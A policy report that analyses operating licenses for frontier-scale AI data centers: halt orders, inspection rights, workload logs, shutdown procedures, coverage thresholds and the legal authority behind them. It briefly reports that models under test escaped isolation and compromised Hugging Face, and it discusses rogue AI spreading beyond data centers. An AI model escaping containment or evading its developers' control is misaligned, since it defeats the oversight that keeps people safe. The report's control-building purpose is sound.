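# License conditions for large AI data centers: suspension orders, inspection, workload logs and shutdown procedures

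## What an operating license for an AI data center would do

An operating license is a government permission to run a facility. The government can attach conditions to the license, and can suspend or revoke it if the holder breaks them. In the United States, nuclear power plants and many telecommunications companies operate under such licenses. To open a very large AI data center under a similar license, the company running it would have to agree to stop computing when lawfully ordered to, admit inspectors, keep records of what its chips do, and maintain a shutdown procedure.

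The matter became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists this alongside similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. By November it was also an election issue. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

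### The chips and the companies

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which chips process huge quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers also do post-training, a further round of adjustment that changes a trained model's behavior or adds skills.

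The largest AI workloads run on frontier-scale clusters, which are groups of AI chips networked to work as one and large enough to train or run the most capable models. Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision.

A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. The estimates here assume 40 percent of that peak, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2×10^25 FLOP. The site could repeat that run in about six days and reach 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield describes as the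 emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, in 29 days. Each day's delay in carrying out a halt order would allow another 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, about a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

A license that covered only training would miss dangers that arise during inference and post-training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as separate capacities, because once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training does nothing about the copies already running. In the July breach, for example, the models got out while they were being tested.

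One job may involve up to three companies: the operator, which runs the data center; the tenant, which rents its chips; and the developer, which makes the model. Some firms fill all three roles. In other cases, the developer and the data center are in different countries. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk recounts in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Sometimes the tenant brings the hardware. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has complained of parties who rented space in local data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them.

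The operator would hold the license and can cut the power, but it may not know what a tenant's computing job does, so it will have to pass some of its duties on to tenants by contract. Operators already receive similar advice about export controls. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), a legal advisory for operators that host AI servers, lists contract terms among the ways to cope with changing export rules.

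### Permits, export licenses and model approval

Governments already regulate data centers, mostly for their effect on neighbors. On November 10, 2026, Thailand's cabinet approved rules that sort data centers into seven classes by electrical capacity and cap the noise of backup generators at 70 dBA at the site boundary, according to VietnamPlus' *Thailand tightens regulations on data centres*. WEMU's *Dingell introduces "Data Center Bill of Rights"* (2026) describes a US bill from Representative Debbie Dingell that would shield residents from higher utility costs and require environmental review and independent noise measurement. Building permits serve a similar purpose, and an operator can meet all of these requirements regardless of what its chips compute.

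An export license is permission to ship goods abroad, and it binds the supplier. The newest American export licensing rule, which the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026, comes close to regulating computation itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are bound for a data center that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The example site has more than 130 times that number.

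Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that Commerce's lawyers had once concluded that the department could not license the provision of computing power, so the rule changes the department's position. But whether the rule applies depends on who the customer is. An operator that already serves restricted customers and fails to get a license faces limits on future chip exports, not an order to stop a job immediately.

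Model approval applies to the AI system, wherever it runs, and does not necessarily give an agency the right to enter the data center that runs it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and "model review processes" (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Under a June 2026 executive order, American developers currently choose whether to show models to the government before release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

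As of early December 2026, no country appears to license AI clusters on the terms described here. Singapore comes closest. It has consulted the public on a Digital Infrastructure Bill that would license major data centers and cloud providers and require them to be resilient and report incidents, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers*. But resilience rules exist to keep services running, which is nearly the opposite of a duty to stop them. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, which would only help a regulator find the chips.

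### The four conditions

The license would contain four conditions:

- A duty to obey halt orders, which gives the government a lawful way to stop some or all computing at the site.
- An inspection right, which lets officials enter the site, see records and question staff, so that they need not take the operator's word for what is happening.
- A workload log of which jobs ran on which chips, for whom, for how long and with how much computation, so that a halt order can name the jobs it covers.
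- A shutdown procedure with time limits, which takes the site from normal running to a safe state: covered jobs stopped, model weights and logs preserved, excepted services still running.

None of these conditions is much use alone. Suppose the regulator of the example site can order a halt but has no workload log, and learns that one tenant's training run is dangerous. Because it cannot tell which of the 100,000 chips are involved, it must stop all of them, including those that serve tenants who have done nothing wrong, and it will hesitate to do so. If it has a log but no right to inspect, it must rely on a file that the suspected party wrote. Inspectors without a log can count the racks but cannot tell by looking at them what they compute.

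A regulator also cannot do the job from outside the site. The Vanguard USA's Malaysian report cites Tom's Hardware's view that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of AI chips at a site from its power use alone. If staff have no agreed shutdown procedure, they will improvise and may destroy the weights and logs that investigators need. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill aimed at companies and their models rather than sites, combines similar elements. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes emergency orders, preserved weights and records, and on-site inspections to verify compliance.

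### Earlier proposals

The parts of this license come from several proposals that had other purposes. The oldest, *Certified Safe* (2024), focuses on models and adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above some large computation threshold would first need a Training Authorization, covering the model's details, a timeline, expected capabilities and security measures. The regulator would monitor training and, while it was under way, work with the developer to draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment and a set of experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of use. The proposal deals with data centers only as the place where training happens, but its principle that a company must accept terms before it starts applies directly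 to them.

Belfield says more about what would happen inside the data center. He sets out four phases, each building on a requirement that governments had already begun to impose: risk assessments before large training runs, better security, usage reports with data center audits, and finally a regulator's decision on release. In the audit phase, auditors of the largest data centers would receive detailed but anonymized usage reports. One technique he cites sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor can detect this without learning the content of the work. Inspectors could later visit, check the chips for tampering and compare what they find with the reports. Belfield wants authorities to halt runs that break the rules, but he doesn't specify how a site would halt them.

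The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff think the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher want to use the switch eventually, but they argue that even people who doubt the extinction argument should want it to exist, since the same powers would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. An operating license would be a domestic, site-level part of such a switch, and one can favor the license without sharing MIRI's forecast.

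The companion paper by Barnett and colleagues is more useful for a drafter because it grades each measure by technological readiness. It rates periodic inspections, continuous monitoring of data centers and controls applied at the data center, such as kill-switches for chips, as "high", meaning they face no technological hurdles. It rates software that monitors AI tasks or analyzes running code as "low", meaning that even functional prototypes are lacking. Barnett and colleagues also warn that such software may be easier to subvert than other methods.

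These estimates are preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, but they suggest that the difficulty is in preventing falsification. Large sites already run scheduling software that assigns jobs to chips, so an honest operator could keep a workload log now, but it will take much longer to develop a log that a dishonest operator cannot falsify.

### Why fix the terms in advance

A government that faces an AI emergency without licenses in place has to do several slow things at once. Its lawyers have to find a statute that lets it order a halt, while its officials find out which site holds the chips and who rents them. They also have to work out how to stop the right jobs and keep the evidence, with engineers who may never have dealt with a regulator. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the infrastructure "must be developed before it is needed", and MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 adds that building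 it could take years, which is a reason to start before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary.

There may be little time to shut down a rogue AI system. Barnett and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward while the system remains inside data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could do it once the system has spread to personal computers.

Drug regulation developed in the other order, with legal powers following a disaster. In 1937, according to *Certified Safe*, an American company shipped 633 crates of a medicine containing a deadly solvent. The Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress gave the agency power to recall and seize products and to inspect factories.

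Licensing a site before it opens also gives the government more bargaining power, because the company still needs permission to operate. Afterwards the company has tenants, contracts and sunk investment, and it can fairly complain that new terms upset plans made under the old ones. Belfield relies on similar leverage from chips, since a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. This argument rests on incentives, not a measured comparison, but recent rules are consistent with it. Thailand promises transitional arrangements for existing data centers, and the Commerce Department gives operators already serving restricted customers 90 days to obtain a license. Governments lose the chance to set terms in advance as sites open, and in Malaysia 55 of 117 approved data center projects have already begun operating.

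Conditions drafted in advance may not fit the emergency, because nobody knows what it will look like. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises a related worry in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may do only what the rules require, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". Regulators can revise a license as they learn, but each revision means renegotiating with a company that is by then an incumbent. This seems a good reason to fix the powers and duties in the license and leave technical detail to documents that are easier to update.

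### The case against licensing clusters

Thierer argues against the AI Kill Switch Act and has not addressed site licenses, but most of his argument applies to them too. He thinks a shutdown power is unlikely to solve the problems it is meant for and "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". *Reason* also raises the harm to innovation, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

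Belfield argues that only a few companies can do frontier training, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend. He may be right about the paperwork, but delay is the bigger cost. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, keeping the example site idle for 90 days would mean $432 million in lost revenue. His argument therefore holds only if the regulator processes the application during construction and meets its own deadlines.

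The worry about power is harder to answer, and supporters of a halt largely concede it. Barnett and colleagues call their measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", and MIRI accepts that any safe path gives fewer parties control over the direction of AI. They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require far more invasive measures, if it worked at all. A domestic license adds one protection, because written grounds for a halt constrain the official as well as the operator. Even so, an agency that can close a business worth billions has influence over it well beyond the license's written terms, and the drafter has to plan for the agency abusing that influence.

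The last objection is that a cluster license regulates the building, when the danger lies in what a model can do. *Certified Safe* itself lists among its major challenges that a computation threshold may fail to filter out safe models. Belfield agrees that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover these only after training, or even after deployment. Computation is a proxy that a regulator can measure beforehand.

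The July breach supports him. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Roll Call reporting cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. A site license covers whatever runs on the chips, released or not. But the proxy depends on the link between large clusters and dangerous models, and Belfield says his proposals lose much of their point if better algorithms, or training spread across many places, break that link.

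## Deciding which sites and companies are covered

A licensing system that uses computation as a proxy for danger has to specify how much computation requires a license. Earlier proposals set the threshold by computing capacity, number of chips or electrical power, and whether a site is covered can depend on which measure is used.

### Computing capacity, chips and power

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, imposed reporting requirements on companies with computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second. The example site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would just reach that threshold if each H100-equivalent were rounded to 10^15 FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP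 per second at 16-bit precision, which leaves the site about 1 percent short. An operator could deliberately build a site just under the threshold, so a drafter who wants to cover sites of this size should set the threshold well below their capacity.

A threshold in FLOP per second also has to specify a number format, because many chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues therefore also score chips by total processing performance, the unit in the Commerce Department's new export rule. This measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives an H100 a score of 15,824.

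MIRI's paper drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. The treaty's threshold for coverage is based on chips and is very low. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, in private ownership, once they had the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Owners of covered clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely.

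MIRI needs such a low threshold because its treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to do that much training, while 1,000 would take 12 days. The threshold for a domestic license can be higher if the license doesn't come with a training ban.

American bills of 2026 mostly define covered data centers by electrical power, because their sponsors are worried about utility costs and pollution. The threshold is 50 MW in H.R. 9183, an environmental reporting bill, and 100 MW in H.R. 9340, a bill on grid costs that the House passed in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Office of Senator Hawley's *GRID Act Final Text* (2026) sets the threshold at 20 MW.

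One H100 draws 700 W, so the chips at the example site would need 70 MW, which already exceeds the 50 MW threshold. The site reaches 100 MW only if the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling add at least 43 percent. A 100 MW threshold might therefore cover one site but not another with the same chips and more efficient cooling.

The table converts the main thresholds into numbers of chips. For thresholds set in megawatts, these numbers are upper limits because they assume that all of a site's electricity goes to H100s.

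| Line | Where it appears | H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI draft treaty | 16 | 0.01 MW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | MIRI draft treaty | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | MIRI draft treaty | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 20 MW | GRID Act | up to 29,000 | up to 20 MW |
| 50 MW | H.R. 9183 | up to 71,000 | up to 50 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP per second | Executive Order 14110 | 101,000 | 71 MW |
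| 100 MW | H.R. 9340 | up to 143,000 | up to 100 MW |

### What happens as chips improve

The megawatt conversions apply only to H100s. If a later chip does twice as much computation per watt, a site just under the 50 MW line could hold up to 143,000 H100-equivalents without a license, which is more than the example site has.

If the threshold is instead set in FLOP per second, the same improvement would let a site reach 10^20 with about 35 MW of chips, so a rule meant for very large data centers would gradually extend to mid-sized ones. This seems the safer error. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly raise what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation, so smaller clusters become more dangerous over time. But if nobody revises the threshold, the regulator will end up processing applications from sites that pose little risk.

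MIRI's draft has a revision procedure that a national regulator could copy. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

Power is still useful as a first screen because utilities already measure it, but it cannot be the only test, since aluminum smelters use comparable amounts of electricity. H.R. 9340 originally applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, and House leaders later narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill*. The screen also has to be much lower than the bills' thresholds, because 10,000 H100s need only 7 MW, and less than 20 MW even if overhead doubles that. A rule might require any data center above 5 MW to declare how many AI chips it has, and then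 use that number to decide whether it needs a license.

### How many sites, and where to set the line

More than 4,000 data centers of all sizes operate in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Bill to Offset Data Centers' Impact on Energy Costs Introduced* (2026). Their total electricity demand gives a rough upper limit on how many sites a given power threshold would cover. The Electric Power Research Institute, cited in WPTV's *Florida Rep. Byron Donalds pushes bill requiring AI data centers*, estimates that data centers could consume up to 9 percent of US generation by 2030. Assuming generation of a round 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, that would be an average of 46 GW, enough for about 460 sites running constantly at 100 MW, 920 at 50 MW or 2,300 at 20 MW. The real numbers are probably much lower, because some sites use far more power than the threshold and many smaller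 sites use part of the total.

The clusters above a given chip threshold are harder to count. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters above a given size falls as a power of that size. Lowering the threshold from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would then cover ten times as many clusters if the exponent is 1, and about three times as many if it is 0.5. They also say that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, so each further cut in the threshold adds many licensees but little computation.

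A regulator could require every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents to register, count the registered clusters, and then license those above a higher threshold. A threshold of around 10,000 H100-equivalents looks reasonable. A site of that size could repeat GPT-4's training in 58 days, and it could run models that someone else had trained at a larger site. It would also be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000.

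The threshold should apply to the number of chips a site is designed to hold. Otherwise an operator could open with 9,000 chips and expand after the regulator had lost its leverage. H.R. 9183 has suitable wording because it counts either peak load or rated capacity. The GRID Act also covers companies that plan to run a data center within five years.

### Who holds the license

The bills differ on which company should be responsible. The GRID Act applies to any private entity that owns, operates or maintains a data center. That could place a landlord, an operator and a maintenance contractor under the same duties, while leaving out a government laboratory. A discussion draft from the Office of Senator Markey makes the owner responsible, who may be a landlord with no control over the machines. It also covers receivers and trustees, which is worth copying because a bankruptcy would otherwise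 leave the site without a responsible party. H.R. 9183 and an amendment from the Office of Senator Durbin make the operator responsible.

Other proposals cover the company behind the model. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate an AI system and exceed certain cost and revenue thresholds, and *Certified Safe* would give its Training Authorization to the developer. A good reason to cover the developer is that it knows what the job is and can stop it everywhere at once. But the developer may be in another country, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3, and someone who has stolen a model's weights won't apply for a license to run them.

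The operator is the better license holder because it has a fixed address and controls the doors and the power. The license should define the operator as whoever can cut power to the chips and let an inspector in. A tenant that leases a whole building and runs its electrical equipment would then count as the operator. If two companies share control, they should hold the license jointly.

Control of the building is not enough, however. Suppose the operator of the example site rents 60,000 of its chips to one tenant, which installs its own software and encrypts its data. The regulator learns that the tenant is training a dangerous model and orders the operator to stop the job. The operator can switch off the racks, but it can't see whether some of the chips are serving the tenant's ordinary customers instead, so it has to stop all 60,000. Cutting the power also destroys any progress since the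 last checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume. The operator can't confirm that a checkpoint exists, because only the tenant can decrypt it, and it can't prevent the tenant from resuming elsewhere with a copy.

The tenant can identify the developer, describe the job and stop it, so it needs duties of its own. The license could forbid the operator to rent more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents to anyone who has not agreed to provide this information, stop the job when ordered and impose the same terms on subtenants. A contract alone would be weak, because only the operator could enforce it, and the operator may be reluctant to act against a customer. The law behind the license should therefore make large tenants directly answerable to the regulator. If the tenant fails to stop the job in the time allowed, the operator would cut the power.

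Under this division, a tenant can still lie to the operator. Revoking the license of an operator that had no way of knowing would be unfair, but an operator that can't lose its license over what it doesn't know has little reason to ask. The license should at least require the operator to check the tenant's declarations against what it can see, such as how much power the chips draw and how much data leaves the building.

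### Splitting a campus

Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Amazon Web Services has proposed an 18-building data center campus near Trenton, Ohio. If the example operator spread its 100,000 chips evenly over 18 buildings, each would hold about 5,600 chips, which together would draw under 4 MW. No building would reach 10,000 H100-equivalents or any of the bills' power thresholds.

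Whether a company can evade the rules by splitting a site into smaller data centers depends on the wording. The amendment from the Office of Senator Durbin applies a 25 MW threshold to each data center separately, so a company could dispute where one data center ends and the next begins. H.R. 9183 avoids this problem by covering connected groups of facilities. The draft from the Office of Senator Markey would let the Federal Communications Commission write rules to prevent evasion later.

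MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed test, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them share a workload. To prevent evasion, the draft bars owners from splitting a cluster to stay below the threshold or rotating chips among unmonitored sites. Owners must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction.

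A national license could adopt most of this, with some changes because its threshold is higher. The regulator should add together all chips under common control on the same or neighboring land, looking through subsidiaries and shell companies. Common control alone should not be enough to combine distant sites, or a cloud company with sites in twenty states would need a license for every small one. Chips at distant sites should be counted together if a fast link joins them, whoever owns them. Scher and colleagues set the cutoff for a fast link at 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Many commercial data centers could exceed it in normal operation, so a national regulator might count only linked sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents each.

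### Spreading one run over several sites

Aggregation fails when one customer uses sites that have different owners and no fast link between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers, a tactic known as compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to money launderers keeping transactions below reporting thresholds. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their results. Twelve sites with 9,000 chips each would together have more capacity than the example site, but none would need a license.

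Slow networks used to make training across separate sites impractical, but newer methods need much less communication. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. A 25-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 7 terabytes in that time, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. A link slow enough to pass MIRI's test could therefore still support a large distributed run.

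It is less certain that such a run would produce a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that, by 2025, startups had used these methods across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters. Those models are small, and the figure is already old. The research also found it unclear how far the methods could keep up with the frontier.

Drafters can address this by attaching some duties to the run itself. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, would have to declare the run and list every site involved, including sites that don't need licenses. A halt order would then apply to the run at all of those sites. Operators of registered clusters would have to ask large customers whether their jobs were part of a declared run.

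An honest developer would comply, but a dishonest one would say no at each site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that providers could look for suspicious traffic, but they would need to share information with competitors, and the developer could disguise the traffic by synchronizing less often. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers other responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold, and getting help from internet providers or intelligence agencies. It warns that lowering the threshold would make oversight harder and more intrusive.

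The memory limit is clever because each site in such a run normally has to hold a complete copy of the model, but it suits MIRI's treaty better than a license. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes, have enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters. But 10,000 H100s have enough for 50 trillion, so a memory limit at the licensing line would not constrain anyone.

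Some critics think governing AI compute is futile. Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as the strongest skeptic, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. The paper acknowledges that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. That would be a bigger problem for a treaty that has to prevent every dangerous run than for a license, which is worth having as long as most leading developers find big clusters cheaper and faster.

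### Moving abroad

An operator that dislikes the terms could build in another country. Mehran Basiratmand of Florida Atlantic University told WPTV that he did not expect a proposed federal mandate on power and water supply to drive companies overseas, because data centers face pushback in many other countries. That may not hold for this license, because a company can budget for a power plant but not easily for a suspension order.

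Duties that apply to a run wherever it takes place would also help here. An American developer would have to declare a large run and obey a halt order even if the chips were in Thailand, although American inspectors could not enter the site or cut its power. The American government could also allow exports of large numbers of chips only if the foreign site accepted equivalent terms. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and would deny countries that stayed out of it chips that could lead to superintelligence.

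None of this applies to a foreign developer using chips from outside the American supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That could be plenty of time to deal with one dangerous model at one American site, but very little if the aim is to hold back the whole field.

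## Finding the legal authority

A regulator can attach conditions only to a permission that the law requires a company to obtain. An American operator needs permits to build a data center, discharge water and run backup generators, but no federal law requires it to get permission before it starts computing. Congress could require a license to run a frontier-scale cluster. Until it does, agencies would have to attach the four conditions to permissions that exist for other purposes, most of which are poorly suited to them.

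### Building, environmental and grid permits

Officials can attach conditions to the several permits that every large site needs, but only conditions that serve the law behind each permit. A Clean Water Act permit can limit what a site puts into a river, but a court would probably strike out a clause about training runs. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance.

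xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis shows how little an environmental law can do about computation. Colossus has more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as the example site, and two advocacy groups are suing xAI for alleged violations of the Clean Air Act there, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Irreversible Harm,' 100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center* (2026). If they win, xAI may have to cut its emissions, but it could then train the same models on cleaner power.

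Federal policy is also making permits less useful for this purpose. Executive Order 14318 lets AI data centers that need more than 100 MW apply for faster federal permitting, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Roy files legislation to track data center water, power use*. Congress has also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would speed up permits for infrastructure. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports votes of 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House, and says President Trump is likely to sign the bill.

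The law firm Sheppard explains in *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) that the bill sets deadlines of one or two years for environmental reviews and extends the maximum term of Clean Water Act permits from five years to ten. Agencies would then have half as many renewals at which to revisit a site's terms. House Speaker Mike Johnson says the bill "ensures permits can't be canceled for political reasons" (RTTNews, *Congress Passes Key Energy And Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposes the bill, argues in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that it would prevent judges from suspending construction, even when the government has skipped the required environmental review.

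Grid permissions come closer to an authority to halt computing, because chips cannot run without electricity. BAAJA recognizes that states may require a data center to accept limits on its grid use as a condition of service, and Texas already has rules for disconnecting large users in an emergency. But these powers exist to protect the electricity supply for other customers, and a regulator could not lawfully use them to stop one tenant's job. A site with its own gas turbines could also keep computing after the utility disconnected it.

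Some states and counties have tried to stop permits altogether. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on AI data centers, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed in the spring of 2026. Hill County, Texas, also voted for a moratorium. A moratorium would give a state time to write operating conditions before more sites open, but sites already running could continue as before.

### Export authorizations

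Export law has a better record of getting inspectors into data centers. In October 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user program to data centers abroad. The program lets approved buyers receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. In return, a data center had to describe its customers and security measures, report regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Such an authorization could also require a workload log and a shutdown procedure, without the host country needing its own licensing law.

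This would help with operators that move abroad to avoid a domestic license. It would not apply to the example site if that site is in the United States, because the chips would not be exported. It also gets weaker once the chips have arrived, because the main threat left is refusing the next shipment. A foreign government could also forbid the operator to obey an American halt order.

### Cybersecurity law and contracts

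American cybersecurity law mostly concerns reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write rules requiring covered companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The agency can subpoena a company that fails to report, but the act gives it no power to enter a data center or stop a computing job.

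A contract can contain all four conditions today if the government has something the company wants, such as land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, and it then invited proposals for each, according to Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025). The department could include a duty to halt, inspections, logs and a shutdown procedure in any agreement to use the land.

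Such a contract would bind only companies that want federal land, and a developer that rents chips there would not have signed it. If the operator refused to halt a job, the government would have to enforce the agreement, possibly in court, while the job continued. The Federal Communications Commission deals with this enforcement problem by making a company's license conditional on keeping its mitigation agreement, a set of security commitments to federal agencies. For data centers, contracts seem most useful as a trial. The government could measure how long a halt takes at a few federal sites before Congress sets a time limit in law.

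### The bills of 2026

None of the main bills before Congress would create the license described here, but two of them contain large parts of it.

Dingell's Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act, H.R. 11175, has the right legal form, a permit system. An Office of Data Center Responsibility in the Energy Department would issue permits for both construction and operation, according to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026). The department would have a year to write the rules, and covered sites built before the law would need permits from 2028. Applicants would disclose the site's expected energy use, water use and life span, along with their arrangements with utilities. The office would publish each application within 30 days so residents could comment.

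Dingell's bill, as Edwards describes it, regulates a data center's effects on the surrounding community. It calls for emergency-preparedness plans between developers and local governments, but he mentions no power to halt computing and no requirement to log what the chips do. A separate House resolution from Representative Ro Khanna, on a *Data Center Bill of Rights*, would only express the view that Congress should enact such rights.

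The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several things listed in the bill, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, according to Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

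An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It would have to describe the dangerous conduct, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. These are good terms for a site license to borrow. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. The operator of the example site would probably be in breach if it received a copy and kept the job running.

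But the FRONTIER Act puts its duties on developers, so the operator would not have to prepare for an order and might have no log to identify the job or procedure for stopping it. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could use the whole example site for four weeks and stay just below that threshold.

Stolen models are another gap. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to. Someone who runs stolen weights has done neither, and is hardly acting in concert with the company that lost them. An order addressed to that company might therefore not bind the thief or the operator, a gap that a site license would not have.

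The FRONTIER Act's only true licenses are for auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to records, staff and systems. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. In 72 hours, the example site could do 10^25 FLOP of training, half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

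The bill would require smaller developers that meet a $1 billion spending threshold to register before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration would require names, addresses, owners and a fee, but no safety test.

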